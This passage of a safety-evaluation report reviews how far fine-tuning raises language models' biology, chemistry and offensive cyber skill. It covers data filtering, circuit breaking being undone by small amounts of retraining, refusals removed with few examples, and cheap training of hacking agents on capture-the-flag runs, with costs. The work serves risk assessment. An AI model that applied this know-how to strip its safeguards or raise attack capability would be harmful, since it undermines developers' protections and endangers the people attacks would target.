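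It is also uncertain how much of the gain was new ability. Repeated attempts by a model without the added training, with software to pick out the correct answers, would be a fairer baseline than a general model's first answer. But extra attempts would not help where the model has no chance of success, and "fewer than 1%" could include many such cases.

Intensive training on these tasks also removed the original model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation. The researchers didn't train ether0 to use tools, and they don't expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry.

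### Predicting drug properties and disease genes

*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training on an even larger dataset. Google fine-tuned its open-weight Gemma-2 models on about 7 million examples from 66 drug-development tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or crosses from the blood into the brain. Training the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, on 67 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²² operations. Under the earlier assumptions, that would cost about $23,000 in H100 time, within the medium budget.

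The 27-billion-parameter model did better than Tx-LLM, which the researchers call the state-of-the-art generalist, on 45 of the 66 tasks and worse on the other 21. Tx-LLM was Google's own earlier therapeutics model, so this comparison doesn't show how far TxGemma was ahead of a frontier chatbot. TxGemma also beat the best specialised program for the task in 26 cases and came close in another 24.

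This second comparison matters for safety because an attacker can also use specialised software. If a fine-tuned language model only matches a program that anyone can download, the fine-tuning may add little to what the attacker could already do, even if it greatly raised the model's score. The language model could still make the work easier for someone who can't operate that program.

Like ether0, the version of TxGemma trained only for prediction was poor at conversation, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate chat version with 70% general examples. They also connected their models to Gemini 2.5, a general model that could call them and other tools. A safety case therefore can't dismiss the risk from a fine-tuned model just because it has become too narrow to plan a project, since a general model can do the planning and call the fine-tuned one.

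Training can also help a model read data that ordinary chatbots handle badly. *BioReason* (2025) describes a system that joins a language model to a model of DNA. Supervised and reinforcement training helped raise its accuracy at predicting disease pathways from 86% to 98%.

OpenAI chose a similarly narrow task to demonstrate reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024. A Berkeley Lab researcher had collected patients' symptoms and the genes responsible from hundreds of papers on rare diseases. According to The Decoder, o1-mini learned to name the gene more accurately than the larger o1, but its accuracy was only 45% at the widest cut-off. *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched a 70-billion-parameter one on a similar task.

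These two results show a small model catching up with or passing a bigger one. They don't measure how much the bigger model would have gained from the same training, and a safety case for a frontier model needs that information.

In later work with Boston Children's Hospital, OpenAI relied more on the software around the model. OpenAI says a reasoning model worked on top of existing genomic software and connected a patient's symptoms with inheritance patterns and genetic variants. TechInformed reports that, in duplicate runs, the model found the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51 solved cases. The two projects' scores aren't comparable, because the later model had far more information about each patient.

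### Extra biology for a frontier model

The projects so far all used models well behind the frontier, so OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are better evidence of what training adds to a strong model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the first of them, released in April, beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a set of biology research tests. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments.

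OpenAI also tested the April model on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting the sequences' function, and around the 84th at designing new ones. These ranks therefore overstate what a user would get from a single attempt.

In June, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 further trained on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two models, which makes it unusually useful evidence. For the tests related to biological risk, it also gives scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer.

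| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | – | 27.5% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | – | 21.6% |
| Applied life-science research | 58.8% | – | 63.4% |
| Predicting the effects of changes to laboratory protocols | 55.8% | – | 63.2% |
| Correcting published protocols | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| Correcting experts' unpublished protocols | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
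| Knowledge relevant to biological risk | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| Identifying proteins that bind to a target | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Designing DNA sequences that bind known proteins | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.6% |

The average gain over GPT-5.5 is less than 3 points. OpenAI states that only the virology score fell, but its tables also show slightly lower protocol and DNA-design scores. These two drops are small enough to be due to chance. On the test of published protocols, the difference is one question out of 108.

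The largest gain, 9 points, was on a test of correcting experts' unpublished protocols. The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that scientists acquire at the bench and seldom write down. It has only 156 questions, so some of the gain could be chance. But the model also gained 7 points on the other test built from laboratory protocols that OpenAI kept private. The two results suggest that training can add practical skill even to a strong model.

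OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and gave access only to organisations it had vetted. The system card doesn't show how much of the gain over GPT-5.5 came from fewer refusals and how much from greater skill. A helpful-only version of GPT-5.5, trained not to refuse, would have been a better baseline.

GPT-5.5 Pro is a useful second baseline because it had no extra biology training. On four of the six risk-related tests, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than the specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 Pro to estimate the effect of biology training, its estimate would have been too low on only two tests, the unpublished protocols and the binding proteins. On the binding proteins test, even GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below the 50% that OpenAI had set as its level of concern.

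OpenAI placed both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at High, below Critical, in biology, so the extra training didn't move the model across a threshold. But the company had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, so the result doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge a customer could add deliberately.

A small rise in a model's average score could also come with a larger rise in the share of tasks it completes. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks in OpenAI's test of applied life-science research and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. The system card's scores for the same test are much closer, at 63.4% and 58.8%. LabCritics counts exact passes, and if the system card's scores give credit for partly correct answers, a modest rise in quality could push many answers over the pass mark. A safety case should therefore check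 how its measure of capability relates to completing a dangerous task.

### Narrow and broad gains

In these results, gains were generally large on narrow tasks with easily checked answers and small in broad expertise. BioReason's rise from 86% to 98% cut the error rate by a factor of seven. In medicinal chemistry, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 failed 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5.

Narrowness may not be the cause, though. Ether0's developers tested it on new problems of the same kinds it was trained on, while most of the medical models were trained on articles and then tested on exams. The chemistry team also used reinforcement learning and started with tasks that general models did badly, which left more room to improve. A fair test would train one copy of a model on narrow tasks and another on a broad subject, with the same budget for each. The gains on unpublished laboratory protocols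 are a partial exception to the pattern, and a model might learn that kind of practical skill from a customer's private records.

Specialised models can lose their lead quickly. Jeong and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, a general model from 2024, outperformed a 70-billion-parameter medical Llama model from 2023 on a public leaderboard of medical questions. There seems to be no published comparison of ether0 with the general models of 2026, so it is unclear whether ether0 still leads in chemistry.

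A specialist model can regain its lead if someone repeats the training on a newer model. OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, built another from GPT-5.5 by June, and was selling GPT-6-Rosalind by November. A biotechnology company could do the same with its own laboratory records whenever a better model becomes available to train. A gain that was small on one model may be larger on the next, so a developer should measure it again when it lets customers train a new model.

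## Can fine-tuning supply hazardous biological knowledge that a model lacks?

GPT-Rosalind-5.5's extra training improved most of its biology scores only slightly, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had already learned much of what it could from published papers. To find out how much text it takes to teach a model a whole field, researchers need a model that hasn't been trained on that field. They can make one with a pre-training filter, which removes documents on the subject before training begins.

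Unlike a password-locked model, a well-filtered model has little hidden knowledge to bring back, so retraining has to teach it the subject.

### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they listed about 6,000 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology and removed any document that contained two or more of them. This removed 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main training set. The filter was deliberately broad, so many of these documents were harmless. In one version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored some. Even the version of the filter that needed the most computing added less than 1% to the computing used for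 training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that uses harmless questions to test background knowledge related to biological weapons. On the 868 questions that were hardest to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a harder version of the exam, which scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. One filtered model scored only a point lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

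A model might also do badly because it has seen few biology exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their list of terms flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them probably reflects a real difference in knowledge.

### Teaching the missing subject

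O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They used 24,453 papers that experts had selected for the purpose, including the papers behind the exam questions. They trained the models on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models' scores rose but remained below the unfiltered model's.

Safeguards that developers add after pre-training failed after much less fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on forbidden subjects. A small amount of training on the papers restored the protected model to the unfiltered model's level. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on unrelated material is therefore unlikely to supply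 the missing knowledge by accident.

The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, because the models did improve with training. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, is more careful. It calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after the retraining. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, and hopes only that it will hold against people who have little of it.

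Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific facts, but not from learning to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Training it to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than training an unfiltered model to do so. They suggest that complying requires only a certain style of response, which a model can learn from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. This difference would also explain why a customer can remove refusals with a few examples but needs far more text to teach a model a subject.

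### What 305 million tokens would cost

The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That would cost about $100 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, though H200s are newer and probably somewhat more expensive. On Tinker, training on 305 million tokens would cost $226 with gpt-oss-120b and $9,760 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The small budget of $50 would cover less than a quarter of the gpt-oss-120b run. The medium budget of $50,000 would pay for more than 200 runs with gpt-oss-120b or five with Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

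The researchers acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very many. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. The researchers think good data may be harder to get than computing power. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, four times the medium budget. That figure is only a rough guide, since it includes the tests and material on subjects other than biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting suitable training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

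A company that already works in the field would avoid most of this expense. A vaccine developer, for example, may have a large library of relevant papers and reports, and staff who know which ones matter. Like the security firm, it has a good reason to train a model on these documents.

A safety case also can't treat 305 million tokens as a proven minimum. O'Brien and colleagues tried only a few similar training runs, and they warn that other methods could probably draw more out of their models. They also trained on the papers as written, and rewriting the same facts in varied forms might have taught the models more.

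Another reason for caution is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were small and only modestly trained, and the unfiltered one did worse on WMDP-Bio than popular open-weight models of similar size. Customers can now train models hundreds of times larger, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that a large filtered model might catch up with fewer tokens.

### Filtering word by word

Filtering training data by whole documents can discard an entire article about farming because of one sentence about a disease, or miss a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

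A classifier marked each token in the training text as medical or not. In one version of the method, loss masking, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, removal, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

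For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the token-removal model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, but its scores in science and other subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably drop.

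The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until these models matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text. For comparison, they included a model that was trained normally on medicine and then put through unlearning, which is meant to erase that knowledge.

| How the developer suppressed medical knowledge | Fine-tuning text needed to catch up, relative to unlearning |
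|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Token removal therefore required almost nine times as much text as document filtering. If the same ratio applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which is far from certain, 305 million tokens would become about 2.6 billion. Training gpt-oss-120b on that many tokens would cost only about $2,000, but few customers have so much text on one hazardous subject.

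The larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their pre-training. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from examples in its prompt. Their largest model had about a quarter as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and neither study tested a frontier model, so we can't tell from either whether filtering would still work in one. Both studies also concern models of written language, which are a different kind of system from models trained on biological sequences such as DNA.

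### Looking up what the model never learned

Filtering a model's training data can't stop the model from using text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the text, but none of the defences they tried, even in combination, withstood fine-tuning together with access to the text.

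The researchers point out that this may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. This applies more to experts than to novices, who may need a model to explain the paper. Still, because the filtered model can look things up, its exam score is a poor guide to what a customer who has the relevant documents could do with it. A developer who relies on filtering should also test the model with such documents in the prompt.

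This weakness could be useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material. A vaccine company could then have the knowledge it needs without anyone training that knowledge into a model.

### What papers leave out

The models that customers can fine-tune today were probably trained on far more biology than the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mention filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Without those details, a safety case can't rely on a model lacking knowledge of a subject. It has to address what fine-tuning could add to the model's existing knowledge of biology.

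Fine-tuning on public text may add little to a model's hazardous knowledge. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open-weight models on public chemistry textbooks added little or nothing to their performance on hazardous tasks, while training on a stronger model's answers added much more. The models had probably learned most of the textbook material in pre-training.

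The tacit knowledge of a customer's staff may be more valuable. A new researcher following a published protocol may have to wait until the cells look healthy, but usually needs someone to show them what healthy cells look like. Experienced staff also know which instructions they can safely ignore, which supplier's product is unreliable, and what to try first when an experiment fails. Papers leave most of this out because journal editors want a result and a short description of the method.

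Laboratory records can contain some of the knowledge a model lacks. A notebook may show that an experiment failed four times, what the researcher changed after each failure, and what finally worked. Emails, training notes for new staff and comments on draft protocols may explain why. These records are useful for training because they link a problem to its solution, and pre-training data is unlikely to include many of them.

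But they are also incomplete. Researchers often don't record what they do by habit, and may not be able to describe it. A notebook entry might read "repeated, worked this time" without a reason, possibly because the researcher didn't know it. Some skill is manual, and a model that learns only from text can at best describe it.

A laboratory probably has too few records to teach a model a whole field. If 20 scientists each write 500 tokens of notes on 200 days a year, they produce 20 million tokens in a decade, about an eighth of the text in the papers O'Brien and colleagues used, counting each paper once. But for a model that already knows the published part of the field, even a small set of notes could matter if it explained a few problems that regularly stop people from succeeding.

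The most relevant evidence is GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain on correcting experts' unpublished protocols. But OpenAI did that training itself, so the gain doesn't show what training on a customer's notebooks would add. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on a laboratory's formal protocols and another on its notebooks, then comparing how well the two diagnose failed experiments that were in neither training set. The laboratory would know why those experiments failed, so it could grade the answers without repeating them.

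### From test scores to laboratory work

A higher score on a biology exam doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full version of WMDP-Bio. Three models each answered about half the questions or more when shown only the answer choices. When the researchers trained their filtered models on biology text that they had deliberately filled with errors, the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the text made the models better at guessing by making them more familiar with biological language.

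A model with real hazardous knowledge may still not help someone do harm. Studies of misuse often measure human uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance compared with public tools such as a search engine.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model improved people's plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The study, mostly by researchers at Amazon, asked people with limited scientific training to write the plans. Some worked with a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan without a model and then revised it with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

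Some plans written with a model's help received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level advice in biology without clearly improving novices' plans, perhaps because a search engine already gives them much of the same information. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found no significant difference in quality between biological plans written with and without the help of 2023 models.

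Tacit knowledge matters most when someone tries to carry out a plan. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in a trial published in February 2026. They compared 77 novices who had help from mid-2025 language models with 76 who had only the internet. Four of those with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. Hong and colleagues had more data on single tasks, and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times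 as likely.

The trial doesn't show what a fine-tuned model would do. A model trained on good laboratory records might have helped the novices a great deal if they failed because the advice was wrong or too general, but better written advice might not have helped much if they failed because they were clumsy with the equipment. Newer models could also give better advice without fine-tuning, and experienced scientists might make better use of either kind of model than novices would.

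A developer could learn more from a trial with a third group using a model fine-tuned on real laboratory records. If this group did no better than people using the original model, the developer would have some evidence that a gain on written tests doesn't carry over to laboratory work. Without such a trial, a safety case should not discount a fine-tuned model's higher biology score just because novices got little measurable help from 2025 models.

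## How far has fine-tuning raised cyber skill?

Several research groups have fine-tuned open-weight models to solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the model must recover a hidden string, and measured the change. A program can check the answer, so the groups didn't need laboratory trials. Most of them reported large gains, but they trained fairly small models, and some of the gains came from better formatting or fewer careless mistakes.

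In these experiments, the model works as an agent. Software runs the model's command on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next command. This repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

### Training on 33 successes

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker with 8 H100-hours of computing and no outside help could improve an agent. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and 90 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model attempted 54 of the challenges once each, and 33 of those runs succeeded. The researchers kept the other 36 for the test.

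They then fine-tuned the model on its own successful runs. They report that after five passes through the data, it did better than the original model on the test challenges, with either one attempt or several at each. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the challenges it had practised on, but its attempts had become less varied, so it benefited less from repeated attempts on both those challenges and new ones.

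Figures in the study's appendix cast doubt on the gain after five passes. On average, the model failed 16.2 of the 36 test challenges before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. By that count, its success rate was 55% before training, 53% after five passes and 54% after ten. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model can improve by training on its own successes.

### Where the 40% gain came from

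Wei and colleagues also reported a gain of more than 40% for 8 H100-hours, which cost less than $36. The largest gain came from refining prompts and retrying, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the 40% figure can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote advice on what to stop doing and what to try next, which the software added to the next prompt. After ten attempts, the model had solved about 81% of the test challenges, a 40% relative increase over the researchers' single-attempt baseline of 58%.

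Most of this improvement came from the extra attempts. When the model made ten attempts without any advice, it still solved about 81%.

Fine-tuning used up most of the same budget. Collecting the successful runs, training on them for five passes and running the test took 7.1 H100-hours. That left enough for at most three more attempts at the test, whereas the model without fine-tuning could make 33 attempts with the whole budget. But fine-tuning could be a better use of compute for an attacker with many targets, because it is done once, while retries are needed for every new target.

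### One chance or many

Some targets limit retries. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call such an environment stateful because it keeps the effects of earlier actions. In a non-stateful environment, an attacker can reset the target or work on identical copies, as with a program stored on the attacker's own computer. The researchers therefore measured success with pass@1 in stateful environments and pass@k in non-stateful ones.

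The security firm works mostly in stateful environments, because its clients' networks record what its testers do and defenders may respond. An attacker on such a network has more reason to improve the model beforehand. Even then, fine-tuning was not the option that used the least compute in the study. Letting the agent take more rounds within its single attempt raised its score until about 40 rounds, which took 2.5 H100-hours.

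All the challenges in the experiment could in fact be reset, so the stateful results show how well an attacker does with one attempt, but not how well it does when a defender reacts.

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers keep adding attempts and rounds until the score stops rising. They compared seven earlier evaluations, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none had tested what a model could gain by training on its own successes.

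### Copying stronger models

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on other models' successful attempts. They set up 658 public challenges and had two stronger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them, sometimes with a published solution as a hint. They then removed the hints from the records and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs.

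The same team also produced training data without needing functional challenges. In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the hacker while another used a published solution to invent plausible computer output. This gave them 9,464 simulated runs.

The team tested both sets of models on 323 challenges from three benchmarks, ranging from high-school to professional level. The table shows the share solved in one attempt.

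| Base model | Before training | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

After training on the 486 real runs, Qwen3-32B did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3-0324 (30.3%) and clearly better than Qwen3-Coder (24.5%), the two models that had produced those runs. This is likely because the training data included only their successful runs, some of which they had completed with a hint. A customer may therefore not need a much better model to produce training data, provided the customer can tell which attempts succeeded.

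The training was also cheap. Two passes through the 486 runs came to at most 32 million tokens, which would cost about $24 on Tinker with gpt-oss-120b, excluding the cost of producing the runs.

Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's score rose almost linearly as they added runs, up to all 486. This trend can't continue for long, since the score would pass 100% before 4,000 runs. With 19 times as many simulated runs, the model scored only 1.5 points higher than with the real ones. Either the model learned less from the simulated runs or the gains were levelling off, and the two experiments don't show which.

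Some of the gains also reflect a low starting score. In the simulated-run study, Zhuo and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Before training, the ordinary version solved 10.8% of the challenges, while a version that another group had already fine-tuned for software engineering solved none. After training, they solved 16.8% and 16.7%. The second version gained almost three times as much, probably because it couldn't work with the agent software at first, but it ended up no better than the ordinary version.

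The study also included the 32-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues used. On the high-school challenges, training on 9,464 runs raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 68.1% to 71.4%. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, allowing ten attempts raised the success rate from 58% to 81%. The two teams used different agent software and slightly different sets of challenges, but retrying appears to have helped this model far more than fine-tuning did.

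### Reinforcement training on cryptography

For *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) wrote a program that generates cryptography challenges and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the easy ones. The training used about 8,000 attempts by the model and only one A100, an older chip than the H100. They report that pass@8 on unseen challenges rose from 0.35 to 0.88.

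The starting score is uncertain, but the gain is large whether it was 0.10 or 0.35. The study's tables give an improvement of 0.78, which implies a starting score of 0.10. A score of 0.35 also can't come from the full test of 50 challenges, because the model would have had to solve 17.5 of them. The 0.35 may be the untrained model's score on the easy challenges alone.

The test challenges came from the same generator as the training challenges, with new keys and hidden strings. On 120 challenges from a public competition, the model that had reached 0.88 scored 0.08, a gain of 0.01. Two other versions, trained with hints, reached 0.18. Most of the public challenges included files that the agent couldn't handle well, which limited how much any training could help.

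Much of the improvement seems to have come from better tool use and step-by-step working, which is how Muzsai and colleagues explain the gains. Before training, the model often wrote working code and then made up an answer instead of running the code. During training, the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%. These skills make a model more useful to an attacker even if it has learned no cryptography, but a stronger model is likely to have them already. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 0.92 on the full test with no extra training.

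### Practising whole break-ins

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for penetration testing, the security firm's trade. They first used reinforcement learning on more than 500 published walkthroughs, rewarding the model for choosing the same commands as the expert. The model then practised on live capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Both stages used LoRA and ran on two H100 chips.

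The researchers tested versions with different parts of the training, giving each version three attempts per task.

| Training | AutoPenBench: solved out of 33 | Cybench: solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement on live challenges | 3 | 4 |
| Both reinforcement stages | 8 | 6 |

The gain of seven tasks on AutoPenBench is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of three on Cybench could be. Some of Cybench's challenges come from Hack The Box, a practice site that also supplied some of the walkthroughs. Kong and colleagues don't describe any check for overlap, so the model may have seen solutions to some of the test tasks.

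On AutoPenBench, the share of intermediate steps the model completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%, while the number of tasks it finished rose from one to eight. This fits the earlier argument that small improvements at each stage can make a large difference to a long task. The researchers note that a model can also finish a task while skipping the listed steps. Either way, a developer who measured only the average share of steps completed would have missed most of the change.

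SFT on the walkthroughs added nothing, although Zhuo and colleagues got clear gains from SFT. The two teams used different base models and different kinds of examples, so one failed run is weak evidence against SFT in general.

### Threat intelligence and security models

Cyber skill also includes an analyst's desk work. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models for threat intelligence, the study of attackers and software flaws to help defenders prepare. In a typical task, the model reads a description of a flaw and assigns the flaw a standard category and a severity score. A program can check the answer, so the researchers used reinforcement learning on 32,000 examples. When the model failed every attempt at a problem, they showed it the answer, had it write an explanation, and trained it on the explanations that passed their checks.

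Across four base models and twelve tests, the average score rose by 15.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the explanations, produced 11.5 of those points. Seven tests covered general knowledge or tasks like those in training, and the other five used tasks or sources that the researchers had reserved for testing. The researchers chose the final version of each model partly by its score on 900 questions that appear in five of the twelve tests, which may have inflated the results. They disclose this and report a separate analysis that excludes those questions.

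Alam and colleagues also tested two security models that other developers had built from Llama-3.1-8B. The original model averaged 48.6, while Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct averaged 51.9 and Llama-Primus-Merged 50.2. Scores on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored 39.2 at identifying attack methods from a description, up from 17.4, but its score for rating the severity of flaws fell from 76.0 to 65.8. Fewer refusals are unlikely to explain this pattern, since the tasks are ordinary defensive work, so the model seems to have gained skill in some parts of the field and lost it in others.

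Refusals are a more serious problem in comparisons of commercial models. Muzsai and colleagues found that OpenAI's content moderation often interrupted o3 during their exercises and lowered its score. A security version of o3 that let those attempts continue would have scored higher without being more skilled.

The same problem applies to OpenAI's GPT-6-Cyber, so only a comparison with a helpful-only version of its base model would show whether the extra training added skill. The result would be useful to other developers because few customers could match OpenAI's data and staff.

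### Do stronger models gain less?

The table compares the six training experiments. Gains are in percentage points unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Base model | Training data | Computing | Reported gain | How the test differed from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33 of its own successful runs | 7.1 H100-hours, including the test | Better after five passes, but the appendix shows a fall of about 2 | New challenges from the same competition |
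| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Generated cryptography challenges | One A100, about 8,000 attempts | Pass@8 from 0.35 to 0.88 | New challenges from the same generator |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Over 500 walkthroughs, then live challenges | Two H100s, time not given | 21 on AutoPenBench, 7.5 on Cybench | Separate benchmarks, possible overlap |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, 8 to 32 billion parameters | 486 runs by stronger models | A100s, time not given | 5.6 to 9.9 | Separate benchmarks, known duplicates removed |
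| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | Eight models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 9,464 simulated runs | – | 4.6 to 16.7 | Separate benchmarks, their competitions excluded from training |
| Alam and colleagues | Four models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 32,000 threat-intelligence examples | About 512,000 attempts | 11.6 to 20.4 | Some similar tasks, some used only for testing |

In the threat-intelligence study, the weakest base model gained more points than the strongest, largely because it had more errors to correct. It rose by 20.4 points from 27.6, while the strongest rose by 11.6 from 48.6. The difference is much smaller as a proportion: training removed 28% of the weakest model's errors and 23% of the strongest's. Some of the weakest model's gain probably came from better formatting, because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions and the marking software counted unreadable answers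 as wrong.

The CTF results show no steady trend with model size. The largest Qwen3 model gained the most from both kinds of run, but the largest ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder model gained the least from the simulated runs, at 4.6 points compared with 10.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

These results don't cover the models that matter most to a safety case. Without any extra training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved 39.0% of the 323 challenges in one attempt, more than any of the fine-tuned models. Customers can now train Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. Such a model has probably learned much of what public walkthroughs could teach it, so it would gain less from training on them. But it would also solve more of the hard practice tasks, so reinforcement training would have more successful attempts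 to use.

### Closer to real operations

A CTF challenge is easier than a real attack in at least one way, because the solver knows that someone has planted a weakness to find. AutoPenBench is somewhat more realistic, since some of its tasks use known flaws in real software. The gain that Kong and colleagues measured on it is therefore more relevant to the security firm than a gain on high-school puzzles, but it is a gain of only seven tasks.

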